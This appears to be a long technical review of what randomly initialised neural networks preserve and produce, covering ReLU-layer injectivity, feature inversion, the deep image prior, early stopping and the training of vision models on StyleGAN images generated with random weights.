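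Random filters need more outputs because they do not come in matched pairs. For any given input, about half the units in a random layer are active, meaning their values are positive and pass through the ReLU. Small changes to the input affect the output only through those units. If an input has n values but fewer than n units are active, some small change to the input leaves the output unchanged. The layer can therefore distinguish all inputs only if at least n units are active for every possible input.

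Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that this requirement produces a sharp threshold. As a layer with independent Gaussian weights and no biases grows, the probability that every input has a different output tends to zero below a certain ratio of outputs to inputs, and to one above it. Xie proved that this ratio lies between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. The result confirmed the formula that Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) had derived with methods from statistical physics in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*.

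The first layer of VGG-19 turns 3 colour values per pixel into 64 responses, a ratio of about 21. The later convolutional layers have ratios of 1 or 2, or less where they follow a pooling layer, which discards three-quarters of the positions. The theorem does not apply to them directly, because convolutional filters share their weights across positions. The theorem also covers the worst possible input, whereas one layer's outputs are only a small part of what the next could receive. Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculated that the extra width a random network needs falls quickly with depth and has almost disappeared by four layers.

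### Distances between images

A layer can give every image a different output and still be impossible to invert in practice if very different images have almost identical outputs. Inversion requires the layer to preserve the distances between images at least roughly.

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that random layers do this for data with a simple enough structure. Photographs probably qualify, because neighbouring pixels are related and a few well-chosen components describe most of a picture. They also showed that an algorithm can recover the input of a layer with an error of order

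w/√m,

where m is the number of outputs and w measures the effective size of the set of possible inputs. The simpler the set, the fewer outputs the algorithm needs. Their analysis covers fully connected layers without pooling, and they left convolutional filters to later work.

Their formula for distances contained a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, corrected. For inputs x and y at an angle θ, the expected squared distance between their outputs is

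½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ · (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

The bars denote length, and the weights have variance 1/m. The result always lies between a quarter and a half of the original squared distance. For two inputs of equal length, the fraction is close to 0.5 when the angle between them is very small, 0.39 at 60 degrees, 0.34 at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 180 degrees. He initialisation compensates for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes, which doubles these fractions, so one layer keeps between half and all of the squared distance.

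A single random layer therefore cannot merge two clearly different images. The shrinkage accumulates over many layers, which is the loss of differences that Luther and Seung described, but it is slow for similar images. Giryes and colleagues estimated that angles below 45 degrees shrink by about 5% per layer, which leaves 44% of the original angle after 16 layers. An optimiser can easily measure differences of that size, so VGG-19 is shallow enough for inversion to work.

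The correction also reversed a conclusion about classification. The corrected formula implies that random layers shrink distances between dissimilar images more than distances between similar ones. Giryes and colleagues had concluded the opposite, which would make random layers natural classifiers, because images from the same category usually lie at smaller angles to each other than images from different categories. Gulcu and Güngör noted that the original experiments agreed with the correction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a random network tended to bring the nearest images of different categories closer together and push the farthest images of the same category further apart.

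### What training changes

A classifier should give the same answer for a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa, so training rewards features that respond weakly to background, pose and lighting. Information about all three is needed to rebuild the photograph from its features.

Giryes and colleagues compared random and trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. Training changed the distance between two randomly chosen images only slightly. It had a larger effect near the boundaries between categories, where it reduced the largest distances within a category and increased the smallest distances between categories. A random network cannot adjust distances by category in this way, because its weights do not depend on the labels.

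Uneven treatment of this kind makes gradient descent slow. If one change to an image affects the features 100 times as strongly as another change of the same size, the squared loss is 10,000 times as steep in the first direction. A step small enough to avoid overshooting there makes almost no progress in the other direction. L-BFGS reduces this problem but does not remove it. The unevenness plausibly explains the gap between 100 and 2,000 iterations, though He and colleagues did not test this.

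Measurements of the filters support this explanation. Gilbert and colleagues computed the coherence of each layer in a trained 16-layer VGG. Coherence is the largest overlap between any two of a layer's filters after scaling them to the same length. High coherence means that some filters repeat much of what others measure. Random filters had lower coherence in every layer. In the second convolutional layer of the last block, for example, the coherence was 0.410 for the trained filters and 0.067 for random filters of the same size.

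Trained and random filters differed much less in reconstruction. Gilbert and colleagues took feature maps from the trained network, passed them through one more layer of either trained or random filters, and reconstructed them by applying the same filters in reverse. The relative error was between 0.86 and 0.99 with random filters and between 0.90 and 1.05 with trained ones, while unrelated feature maps score 1.41. Random filters were slightly better at all four depths. If the same is true of other layers, the poor inversions of the trained VGG-19 probably come from small disadvantages that build up over many layers.

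A trained network can still preserve every difference between its inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models give different internal representations to different texts, both at initialisation and after training. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no two texts with the same representation. The proof relies on text being made of discrete symbols, so it does not carry over to photographs in a convolutional classifier. In practice, the size of the differences matters for image networks too, because an optimiser cannot use differences that are too small to measure.

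### Information about one image and information about images

Feature inversion tests whether a network keeps the information in a given image, not whether it describes images in general. A network that copied its input would allow perfect inversion of any photograph, yet it would contain no information about what photographs look like. The same is true of a network that shuffled the pixels in a fixed, known order.

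The theory of random layers supports the same distinction. Gaussian weights favour no particular direction, so Giryes and colleagues' guarantee covers any set of inputs with a simple enough structure, whether or not they look like photographs. A model of images would have to favour photographs over static. In He and colleagues' experiments, the details of the monkey came from features they had computed from a photograph of that monkey.

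*Why are deep nets reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) studies a way to reverse a layer without an original photograph. The method starts with a set of feature values h, multiplies them by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix, applies a ReLU and randomly sets many of the results to zero. Feeding the resulting input forwards through the layer, with a suitable bias, approximately gives h again. The procedure is not designed to recover the input that originally produced h.

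A simplified version without the ReLU shows why this works. Let W be a table of independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x = Wh, where h has m entries and x has n. Applying the same weights in the other direction gives WᵀWh. Each entry of WᵀWh contains the matching entry of h multiplied by about n, because that entry's weights are squared and summed. The other entries of h add terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave noise of order √(nm) if the entries of h are about 1 in size. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the signal is about 10,000 and the noise about 1,000. In the full version, the bias and the ReLU remove most of the noise where h is zero, so n doesn't need to be so much larger than m.

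Arora and colleagues proved this for networks of up to three layers, and remarked that it holds even for "untrained/useless" ones. The proof shows only that the generated inputs give the right features, not that they look natural. In their experiments, the synthetic images seemed to improve with training and ended up "somewhat reasonable". Training accounted for at least some of their resemblance to real images, though the reversibility came from the random weights.

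Gilbert and colleagues turned their reconstructed feature maps back into pictures using a separate decoding network trained on many photographs. The decoder also received a record of which position held the largest value in each pooling window of the original image. When they replaced the feature maps of the fourth block with pure noise, the decoder still produced a rough version of the photograph, with a relative error of 0.436. With maps reconstructed through random filters, the error was 0.357. Most of the apparent success at that depth therefore came from the trained decoder and the pooling record, so a good picture from this process is weak evidence of what the random filters preserve.

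An attacker needs a network that preserves differences between inputs, but has less information than someone inverting features. Feature inversion uses every response in a layer, often more than 100,000 numbers. An attacker doing adversarial reprogramming has only the scores from a fixed readout, and must make them fit a new task for many inputs at once.

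## Fitting an untrained generator to a single image

Texture synthesis and feature inversion keep the random weights fixed and change the pixels of an image, whereas the deep image prior changes the weights. A convolutional network with random starting weights outputs an image, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until that image resembles a damaged photograph. Stopping at the right moment gives a picture with most of the damage gone. Ulyanov and colleagues, who invented the method, used it to remove noise, enlarge small pictures and fill in missing pixels.

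The network is untrained in the sense that nobody has fitted it to a dataset. Fitting it to the damaged photograph, the only picture used, still changes its weights over hundreds or thousands of steps, so the network that produces the final picture is no longer random. Each new photograph requires new random weights and several more minutes on a graphics processor.

### The procedure

Many clean pictures could have led to the same damaged one, so a restoration method needs some way to choose between them. Conventional methods look for the image x that minimises

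E(x; x₀) + R(x),

where x₀ is the damaged image, E measures how badly x accounts for it, and R is a penalty on implausible images. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat areas. Ulyanov and colleagues dropped R and instead required x to be the output of a network, x = f(z; θ), with input z and weights θ. To remove noise, their method works as follows:

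1. Fill the input z with random numbers. They used 32 feature maps of the same width and height as the photograph, and usually kept them fixed.
2. Draw the starting weights θ at random.
3. Pass z through the network to get an image, and compute the loss ‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖², the sum of squared differences from the noisy photograph.
4. Change θ by one step of gradient descent, then return to step 3.
5. Stop after a set number of steps, such as 1,800, and keep the current output.

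The default network has an hourglass shape. Its first half shrinks the feature maps, and its second half enlarges them by upsampling, which inserts new pixels between the old ones. Skip connections carry some feature maps from the first half to the second. The network has about 2 million weights, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. With so many weights, the network can eventually reproduce the noise as well as the photograph, so step 5 stops the fitting before that happens, which is called early stopping.

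For other kinds of damage, only the loss changes. For enlarging a picture, the loss compares a shrunken copy of the network's output with the small original. For filling in missing pixels, called inpainting, the loss covers only the known pixels. Fitting these also changes the missing pixels, because every filter in the network acts on the whole image. Gradient descent on the pixels themselves would leave the missing ones unchanged, because the loss does not depend on them.

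### Natural images are faster to fit than noise

Ulyanov and colleagues tested how quickly the network could reproduce four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels in random order, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two. The scrambled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the arrangement of the pixels must cause the difference in speed.

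The network fits the photograph in a noisy image faster than it fits the noise, so for a while its output contains most of the photograph and little of the noise. Compression damage is also slow to fit. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to a heavily compressed JPEG image, and after 2,400 steps the output lacked the blocks and halos that compression had caused. After 50,000 steps, the output contained them.

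### How good the restorations are

Researchers usually score a restoration by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares it with the clean original:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M²/MSE).

M is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared error per pixel value. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. An increase of 10 dB cuts the squared error to a tenth, and an increase of 3 dB cuts it to about half. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 gives an MSE of 625 and a PSNR of 20.2 dB.

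| Task | Deep image prior | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise of standard deviation 25 from nine colour images | 29.22 dB | Non-local means 30.26, BM3D 31.42 |
| Enlarging the Set5 images four times | 29.90 dB | Bicubic interpolation 28.43, SRResNet 32.10 |
| Enlarging the Set14 images four times | 27.00 dB | Bicubic interpolation 26.05, SRResNet 28.53 |
| Filling in a random half of the pixels in 11 greyscale images | 33.48 dB | Convolutional sparse coding 31.19 |

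Of these methods, only SRResNet was trained on a large collection of photographs. Non-local means and BM3D find similar patches within the noisy image and combine them to reduce the noise. The deep image prior beat non-local means only when Ulyanov and colleagues averaged the outputs of the last steps, which raised its score to 30.43 dB. Also averaging two separate runs raised it to 31.00 dB, still below BM3D. For enlargement, they judged by eye that the method closed most of the gap between simple interpolation and trained networks, but measured by PSNR it closed about 40%. Its clearest success was inpainting, where it beat sparse coding on all 11 images.

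The method can also fill some large holes in an image by extending the surrounding textures. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to work where filling the hole requires knowledge of the world, as with a missing part of a face.

They also used the generator for feature inversion, reconstructing images from the features of AlexNet, a trained classifier. The images were much clearer than those obtained with a total-variation penalty, even for AlexNet's fully connected layers.

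### Fixed smoothing filters and the order of fitting

One explanation of the deep image prior is spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit a network's output to the low frequencies of an image first. Low frequencies form broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies form fine detail. In a photograph, strength falls steeply as frequency rises, whereas random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A generator with this bias will therefore fit most of a photograph before it fits most of the noise.

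Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, traced the bias to a particular component. They studied the deep decoder, a simpler generator that Heckel and Hand had introduced in 2019. Its only trainable weights mix the feature maps at each pixel. All exchange between neighbouring pixels happens in the upsampling steps, which use a fixed smoothing filter. Each layer computes

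Bᵢ₊₁ = cn(ReLU(Uᵢ Bᵢ Cᵢ)),

where Bᵢ holds the feature maps, Cᵢ the trainable weights and Uᵢ the fixed upsampling. The function cn rescales each feature map, much as batch normalisation does.

One experiment fitted two kinds of generator to a medical test picture and to pure noise. The generator with fixed smoothing filters fitted the picture much faster than the noise. The one with ordinary trainable filters fitted the picture only slightly faster, and the difference vanished in very large networks. Using the same filter at every position is therefore not enough to make the picture much faster to fit than noise. Ulyanov and colleagues' network also contains fixed smoothing filters, because standard upsampling interpolates between pixels.

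The mathematics starts from a linear approximation. For small changes in the weights,

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ are the starting weights and the table J lists how much each output pixel changes when each weight changes. Any image is a sum of certain patterns determined by J. For each pattern i, a number σᵢ measures how strongly the output can change along it. If the output starts near zero and the step size is η, then after t steps the fraction of pattern i still missing from the output is

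(1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ.

If ησᵢ² is 0.1 for a smooth pattern and 0.001 for a fine one, gradient descent fits 99.5% of the smooth pattern but only 5% of the fine one in 50 steps. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted more than 99% of both.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that a very wide two-layer deep decoder behaves in this way. Its patterns are close to ordinary waves, and the values σᵢ depend only on the fixed filter. For the usual interpolation filter, they are large for slow waves and tiny for fast ones, and a wider filter increases the contrast. If a clean signal of n values consists of only the p slowest waves, stopping at the right time leaves a squared error of at most about

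c · (p/n) · (total squared noise),

where c is a constant. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a tenth of the waves are enough to describe the signal, for example, roughly nine-tenths of the noise disappears.

The proof applies only to networks far wider than any in use. It requires at least C·n/ε⁸ feature maps, where C is a constant that depends on the filter and ε is an allowance for extra error. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 million times C·n, whereas practical generators often have 128. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore ran a numerical test on a four-layer decoder with 64 feature maps. Its strongest patterns resembled slow waves both at the start and after 3,500 steps. This suggests the same mechanism operates in networks of ordinary size, at least in the deep decoder.

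Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also compared denoising methods on 100 photographs. A deep decoder with early stopping reached 28.08 dB, Ulyanov and colleagues' network 25.76 dB and BM3D 25.52 dB. BM3D had scored highest in the earlier comparison, so the ranking isn't stable. One difference between the two comparisons is that Heckel and Soltanolkotabi added the same noise to all three colour channels.

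A small enough deep decoder hardly needs early stopping, because it has too few weights to reproduce much noise. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, give its standard size as 100,224 weights, about an eighth of the numbers in a 512-by-512 colour image. Heckel and Hand proved a limit for a decoder with one layer and k feature maps, which enlarges an input of n₀ pixels to n pixels. With high probability, the fraction of the squared noise that it cannot reproduce is at least

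1 − 20 · k² · log(n₀)/n,

provided that k² · log(n₀)/n is no more than 1/32. For 16 feature maps and an enlargement from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 pixels, the fraction is 78%. With 128 feature maps the condition fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee at the usual width. A small decoder also has trouble with fine textures, for the same reason that it has trouble with noise.

### Exact fits without early stopping

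Early stopping is unnecessary for some tasks. *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) used an untrained network to recover an image from noise-free measurements, each a random weighted sum of all the pixels. There were a quarter as many measurements as pixels, so infinitely many images matched them exactly. Gradient descent ran until it stopped making progress and still ended close to the true image.

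The linear approximation explains why. Gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit that requires the smallest change in the weights. Smooth patterns need only small changes because their σᵢ is large, so the result is a smooth image. If each σᵢ² is γ times the previous one, and the true image uses only the first m/3 patterns, then with m measurements the squared error is at most

C · γ^(m/3)/(1 − γ)

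times the squared size of the image, where C is another constant. With γ = 0.9 and 300 measurements, that is about 0.0003 times C. As the theory predicts, the network recovered a smooth picture more accurately than a picture of grass.

Evidence from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is mixed. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that running to convergence worked well, but Alkhouri and colleagues used the ordinary deep image prior on a knee scan with a quarter of the usual measurements and found that quality peaked at step 240. The network later added false detail at frequencies the scanner had not measured.

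### The wide-network limit

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) studied which images a generator favours before any fitting. As the number of feature maps in each layer grows without limit, the output of a convolutional network with random weights and random input behaves as a draw from a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points, here pixels, have a joint normal distribution. Each pixel averages zero across draws, so the distribution is fully specified by its covariance, which describes how strongly pixels vary together. The architecture and the distribution of the input determine the covariance, which in this case depends only on the distance and direction between two pixels.

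Let ρ be the correlation between two pixels of the input, and let θ now stand for the angle whose cosine is ρ. After a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution, the correlation becomes

ρ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

If the input is pure noise, ρ is 0 for any two different pixels, and the formula gives 0.32. Another such block raises the value to 0.49. Both values are the same whether the pixels are neighbours or on opposite sides of the image. Convolutions and ReLUs alone therefore give every pixel a shared brightness plus its own noise, with no smooth shapes. Smoothness has to come from the upsampling or from an input that is already smooth. Cheng and colleagues found long-range correlations when they added downsampling and upsampling to a network with pure noise as its input. Their result agrees with Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's experiment on fixed filters, although the two groups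 used different methods.

A Gaussian process can also restore an image without gradient descent, because a standard formula gives the expected value of each missing pixel from the known ones. Cheng and colleagues compared this formula with a fitted network on inpainting a 64 by 64 pixel image. As they increased the network's feature maps from 16 to 512, its PSNR approached that of the formula. So for small networks, the covariance set by the architecture accounts for most of the result. Whether deeper networks also match their Gaussian processes remained open, and checking would be difficult because the formula needs 233 GB of memory for a 500 by 500 pixel image.

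This explanation is limited because the formula fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of the known ones. The weights depend on where those pixels are, not on what they show, so it would fill a hole in a brick wall the same way as a hole in a lawn. But Ulyanov and colleagues' network extended the surrounding texture into holes, which probably depends on how its features change during fitting.

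### Architecture, starting weights and optimiser

Alkhouri and colleagues describe another explanation, which treats the image as a table of numbers X that the network computes as a product, X = UUᵀ. If U starts close to zero and gradient descent takes tiny steps, then under certain conditions on the measurements it finds an X with a small nuclear norm. Such a table tends to combine a few repeated patterns, as in a picture of stripes. The proof applies to a two-layer network without nonlinearities, so it is only an analogy for a convolutional generator.

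The explanations divide the credit differently:

| Explanation | Architecture | Starting weights | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of fitting | The fixed filter makes smooth patterns fast to fit | Any typical random draw will do | Gradient descent, which must stop early if there is noise |
| Wide-network limit | Sets the covariance between pixels | The individual draw has no influence | Not essential, since a formula can replace it |
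| Product of two tables | Only the product form matters | Must be close to zero | Tiny steps lead to a simple solution |

None of these results depends on a particular set of random starting weights. Cheng and colleagues repeated their denoising tests ten times, and the average PSNR over nine images had a standard deviation below 0.1 dB for every version of the method. The architecture matters much more. In Ulyanov and colleagues' inpainting examples, deeper networks did better and skip connections made the results much worse. Skip connections did work well in their denoising network.

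Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, point out that the theory's linear approximation does not hold for Adam, the optimiser most people use. Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, proved that fitting with momentum can also recover a signal, and gave a limit on when to stop. But their networks are fully connected, so the proof does not explain a preference for natural images.

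### Choosing when to stop

In the linear approximation, the error has two parts. Let rᵢ = 1 − ησᵢ², let aᵢ be the amount of pattern i in the clean image, and let v² be the variance of the noise. For noise removal, the formula that Alkhouri and colleagues give for the expected squared error after t steps becomes

Σᵢ aᵢ² rᵢ²ᵗ + v² Σᵢ (1 − rᵢᵗ)².

The first sum is the part of the picture still missing, which shrinks over time, and the second is the noise that has entered, which grows. The best stopping time balances the two and depends on aᵢ, which nobody knows without the clean image. Alkhouri and colleagues fitted four photographs of cats using the same network, starting weights, input and noise level, and each photograph had a different best stopping time.

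One common stopping rule measures how much the output varies over a window of recent steps. The variation is large while the picture forms, small when the output has settled, and larger again once noise enters, so the rule stops the fitting at the minimum. Arridge and colleagues tested it on real X-ray measurements of a walnut, reconstructing a slice of 501 by 501 pixels from 7,680 measurements, about 3% of the number of pixels. They also tested several modifications of the deep image prior, with settings chosen to give the highest PSNR.

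| Version | Best PSNR during fitting | PSNR at the rule's stopping point | PSNR after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| Rough reconstruction as the input | 28.61 | 28.04 | 17.61 |
| Added total-variation penalty | 28.40 | 27.52 | 26.32 |
| Self-guided (input also adjusted) | 28.83 | 26.11 | 28.82 |
| Added pretrained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

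Total variation without a network scored 26.88 dB when its strength was tuned against the true image. The original method could beat this score, but the automatic rule stopped it about 900 steps too late, after the advantage was gone. The self-guided version, which adjusts the input together with the weights and averages the outputs, needed no stopping rule because its final picture was almost as good as its best. The test used only one walnut, and Arridge and colleagues note that performance varies greatly between problems.

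Cheng and colleagues avoided early stopping in another way, by adding random noise to every weight update and averaging the outputs of thousands of later steps. This approximates an average over all the networks that explain the data reasonably well. On the nine colour images, it scored 30.81 dB. The best version with early stopping scored 30.33 dB, even though they chose its stopping point using the clean images. BM3D scored 31.68 dB in their comparison. A penalty on large weights alone did not prevent overfitting.

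### Pretrained models and scientific uses

The deep image prior's main competitors are now diffusion models, which learn from large image collections to turn noise into pictures step by step. Alkhouri and colleagues compared them with two improved versions of the deep image prior on MRI, X-ray tomography, inpainting and deblurring. They report that the two versions, which use no training data, matched or beat the diffusion models, most clearly in the two medical tasks. But the comparison shows only example images, and several of the researchers had developed the winning methods.

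In the walnut results, by contrast, training data evidently supplied information that the architecture did not. The denoiser, pretrained on other images, raised the best PSNR by 2.4 dB over the original method, while none of the versions without it gained more than about 0.25 dB. Researchers have also combined the deep image prior with diffusion models, for example by using a diffusion model to refine the network's input during fitting.

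The method is most useful where training data are scarce. Arridge and colleagues give as examples positron emission tomography, which images radioactive tracers in the body, and electrical impedance tomography, which forms images from electrical measurements. They consider three-dimensional imaging especially promising because few suitable datasets exist.

Networks that aren't convolutional can also be fitted this way. *Revolutionizing Diffusion MRI Microstructure Mapping via Global Inversion* (Wan, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) estimates properties of brain tissue from scans that measure the movement of water. It fits a network that takes a position in the brain as input and outputs the tissue properties there. On 20 simulated volumes, the network had the lowest error for the spread of nerve-fibre directions, 0.022 against 0.044 for the next-best established method. But its error for the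 fraction of freely moving water was 0.870, against 0.117 for a competing neural method. The correct values aren't known for living brains, so on those scans the researchers could check only how well the estimates reproduced the measurements and whether the maps looked plausible.

### A preference for certain images

The architecture and the fitting process bias the output towards images in which nearby pixels are similar. Ulyanov and colleagues also expected some bias towards repeated patterns, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Both properties are common in photographs, but neither specifies an object or a scene. A stationary Gaussian process with zero mean, for instance, can make nearby pixels similar without making any particular object or scene more likely.

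The walnut experiment gives an idea of how little the random weights contain. Before fitting, the random network's output had a PSNR of about 6 dB. Arridge and colleagues also pretrained the same kind of network on synthetic pictures of ellipses, and its first output had a PSNR of about 24 dB. Part of that difference came from the pretrained network's input, a rough reconstruction of the walnut. During fitting, however, the random network reached a peak PSNR about 0.6 dB higher than the pretrained network's. The detail came from the measurements, which gradient descent had used to set about 3 million weights.

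An attacker who can change only a network's inputs has no access to its weights. The deep image prior shows that a random network is a good starting point for fitting one image, but not that its fixed weights can already perform a useful task.

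## Images drawn from generators with random weights

A network with random weights is a generative model in the strictest sense when it turns random numbers into an image without being given a picture to match. Baradad and colleagues made large collections of such images to test whether a vision model could learn from them instead of from photographs.

Baradad and colleagues used StyleGANv2, a convolutional network that produces lifelike pictures once trained. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), usually trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. The researchers skipped this training and varied only how they set up the starting weights and noise.

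### Four ways to initialise a StyleGAN

With the default initialisation, StyleGANv2's images lack fine detail. The network can add detail through noise maps, grids of random numbers fed into each layer, but by default these have no effect until training begins. Baradad and colleagues designed three other versions, each with a known property of photographs added by hand.

| Version | Property of photographs added | Method |
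|---|---|---|
| Default | None | Standard random weights |
| High-frequency | Strength falls gradually as frequency rises | Noise maps with strength proportional to 1/f^α at frequency f, and filters drawn from a set of 3×3 wavelets |
| Sparse | Detail is concentrated in a few places | Noise maps multiplied by a random pattern that is weak in most places and strong in a few, plus random biases |
| Oriented | Edges and lines have clear directions | One wavelet for each input feature map, shared by all output feature maps |

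The exponent α is a random number between 0.5 and 2, the range typical of photographs. With α = 1, doubling the frequency halves the strength. The sparse version builds on the high-frequency one, and the oriented version on both. In the oriented version, output feature map k is

yₖ = Σₗ aₖₗ (xₗ ⋆ fₗ) + bₖ,

where xₗ is input feature map l, fₗ is its wavelet, ⋆ denotes convolution, aₖₗ is a random amplitude and bₖ is a bias. Every output map therefore mixes the same filtered inputs in different proportions. Baradad and colleagues judged that the sparse images still had no discernible structure, whereas the oriented ones had visible streaks and edges.

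None of the four networks was trained on a dataset. But the last three contain information about photographs, because people chose the noise and the filters to match what earlier researchers had measured in photographs. Only the default version shows what the architecture and ordinary random weights produce by themselves.

### Training a vision model on the samples

To measure how useful the images were, Baradad and colleagues generated 105,000 from each source and trained AlexNet on them. Because the images have no labels, the team used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered crops of the same image and different features to crops of different images. They then froze the network and trained a linear readout on labelled photographs from 100 ImageNet categories.

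| Images used for training | Accuracy on 100 categories |
|---|---|
| None (random AlexNet) | 21% |
| Noise with a photograph-like spectrum | 31% |
| Fractals | 33% |
| StyleGAN, default | 34% |
| StyleGAN, sparse | 40% |
| Noise with photograph-like spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 40% |
| Overlapping textured squares | 41% |
| StyleGAN, high-frequency | 42% |
| StyleGAN, oriented | 43% |
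| Photographs of places | 55% |
| Photographs from the same 100 categories | 63% |

Samples from the default StyleGAN closed about a third of the gap between a random AlexNet and one trained on photographs of the test categories, and the oriented samples closed about half. But simple noise with three hand-set statistics did better than the default StyleGAN, so this benefit doesn't require a deep generator.

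The ranking also depended on the test. The default samples led to 67% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, the best result of any source, while the three collections of photographs led to at most 46%. The default samples also narrowly beat photographs on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Fine detail may matter less for such small pictures.

Baradad and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on a larger scale, with a ResNet-50, 1.3 million images per source and all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Training on the oriented samples gave 38.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for a ResNet-50 with random weights, 55.6% for training on photographs of places and 67.5% for training on ImageNet photographs. A mixture of four synthetic sources reached 40.1%. The test did not include the default StyleGAN.

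Across the synthetic sources, accuracy rose with the variety of the images and with how much of the range of real photographs they covered. It fell as the share of realistic images rose, because the more realistic sources, such as computer-generated scenes, tended to be repetitive. A vision model can therefore learn useful edge and texture detectors from images that contain no objects. The readout learned the object names used in the test entirely from labelled photographs.

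### Energy distributions

Two of the original researchers, Antonio Torralba and Phillip Isola, returned to these images five years later. Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, asked how probable each synthetic image would be if it were a photograph. They used a model trained on ImageNet that assigns every image x a probability density p(x), and defined the image's energy as

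E(x) = −log p(x).

Energy is low in scenes with large plain areas and high in scenes full of texture. Real photographs vary widely in energy, so a good synthetic collection should have the same distribution of energies.

Choi and colleagues compared collections of images by replacing each image's energy with its percentile among real photographs. For photographs, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mismatch score is the average distance the synthetic images' percentiles would have to move to be spread evenly too. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 if every image lies at the same extreme.

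They then repeated the 2021 test. In the results below, "readout only" means the pretrained network stayed frozen, and "fine-tuned" means its weights could also change.

| Source | Energy mismatch | Readout only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, default | 0.479 | 35.3% | 64.8% |
| StyleGAN, high-frequency | 0.085 | 39.6% | 66.2% |
| StyleGAN, sparse | 0.278 | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| StyleGAN, oriented | 0.355 | 39.1% | 65.8% |
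| Noise with spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 0.049 | 38.8% | 65.6% |
| Noise with spectrum only | 0.314 | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| Overlapping textured squares | 0.261 | 41.0% | 68.2% |

The default StyleGAN had the worst mismatch of the 14 sources in this test. Its score of 0.479 means almost all its images lie at one extreme of the range for photographs. This is probably the low-energy extreme, because the images lack fine detail. Pure Gaussian noise, which Choi and colleagues scored in a separate test, lies at the high-energy extreme and scores 0.500. The StyleGAN result fits a 2021 observation that the default StyleGAN was the only source whose spectrum fell outside the usual range for photographs.

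The new results also change the ranking. The high-frequency version is now the best of the four StyleGANs, although it leads the oriented version by only half a percentage point with a frozen network. Three kinds of overlapping shapes beat every StyleGAN. In 2021, the best predictor of accuracy was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a trained classifier's features on two sets of images. In the new test, the oriented StyleGAN has by far the best FID of the 14 sources but ranks only fifth in accuracy with a frozen network.

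Energy mismatch does not reliably predict frozen-network accuracy in general. Among the four StyleGANs, the rank correlation between the two is −0.80, but one in six random orderings of four items would agree at least as well. Across all 14 sources, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.26. Spectrum-only noise matched the energies of photographs better than the default StyleGAN did, yet was much worse for training. Choi and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.87, in a separate test of nine other sources with a newer kind of vision model. They note that matching energies does not guarantee that a collection covers the same subjects as real photographs.

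### Reaching a given picture through the input

A random generator might produce a recognisable picture for some rare input, even if it almost never does so for a random one. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Generator Reversal*, searched for such inputs. They kept a generator's weights fixed, started from a random input z, and used gradient descent on z to bring the output G(z) closer to a chosen image. The deep image prior instead fixes the input and optimises the weights.

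Kilcher and colleagues tried this with random weights on three collections of images. The average error fell quickly, and the general outline of each picture was recognisable after only 5 steps. The evidence is error curves and a few randomly chosen examples after 5, 20 and 400 steps. The researchers expected trained generators to do better, and regarded random weights as a kind of worst case.

The generator cannot match every photograph exactly, because it takes far fewer numbers as input than an image contains. In *Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models* (2017), a revised version of the paper, the standard generator takes 20 numbers, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288. Kilcher and colleagues also argued mathematically that gradient descent finds the right input if it starts close enough, but this argument covers only images that the generator can produce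 exactly.

The outline comes from the chosen picture, because gradient descent searches for an input z whose image resembles it. The random generator can produce images varied enough to include a rough match, but its inputs are not organised by subject. Kilcher and colleagues found inputs for 1,024 handwritten digits and compared the distances between different digits' clusters with the distances within them. The ratio was 0.1 for an untrained generator and 1.9 for a trained one, so inputs for the same digit formed clear groups only after training.

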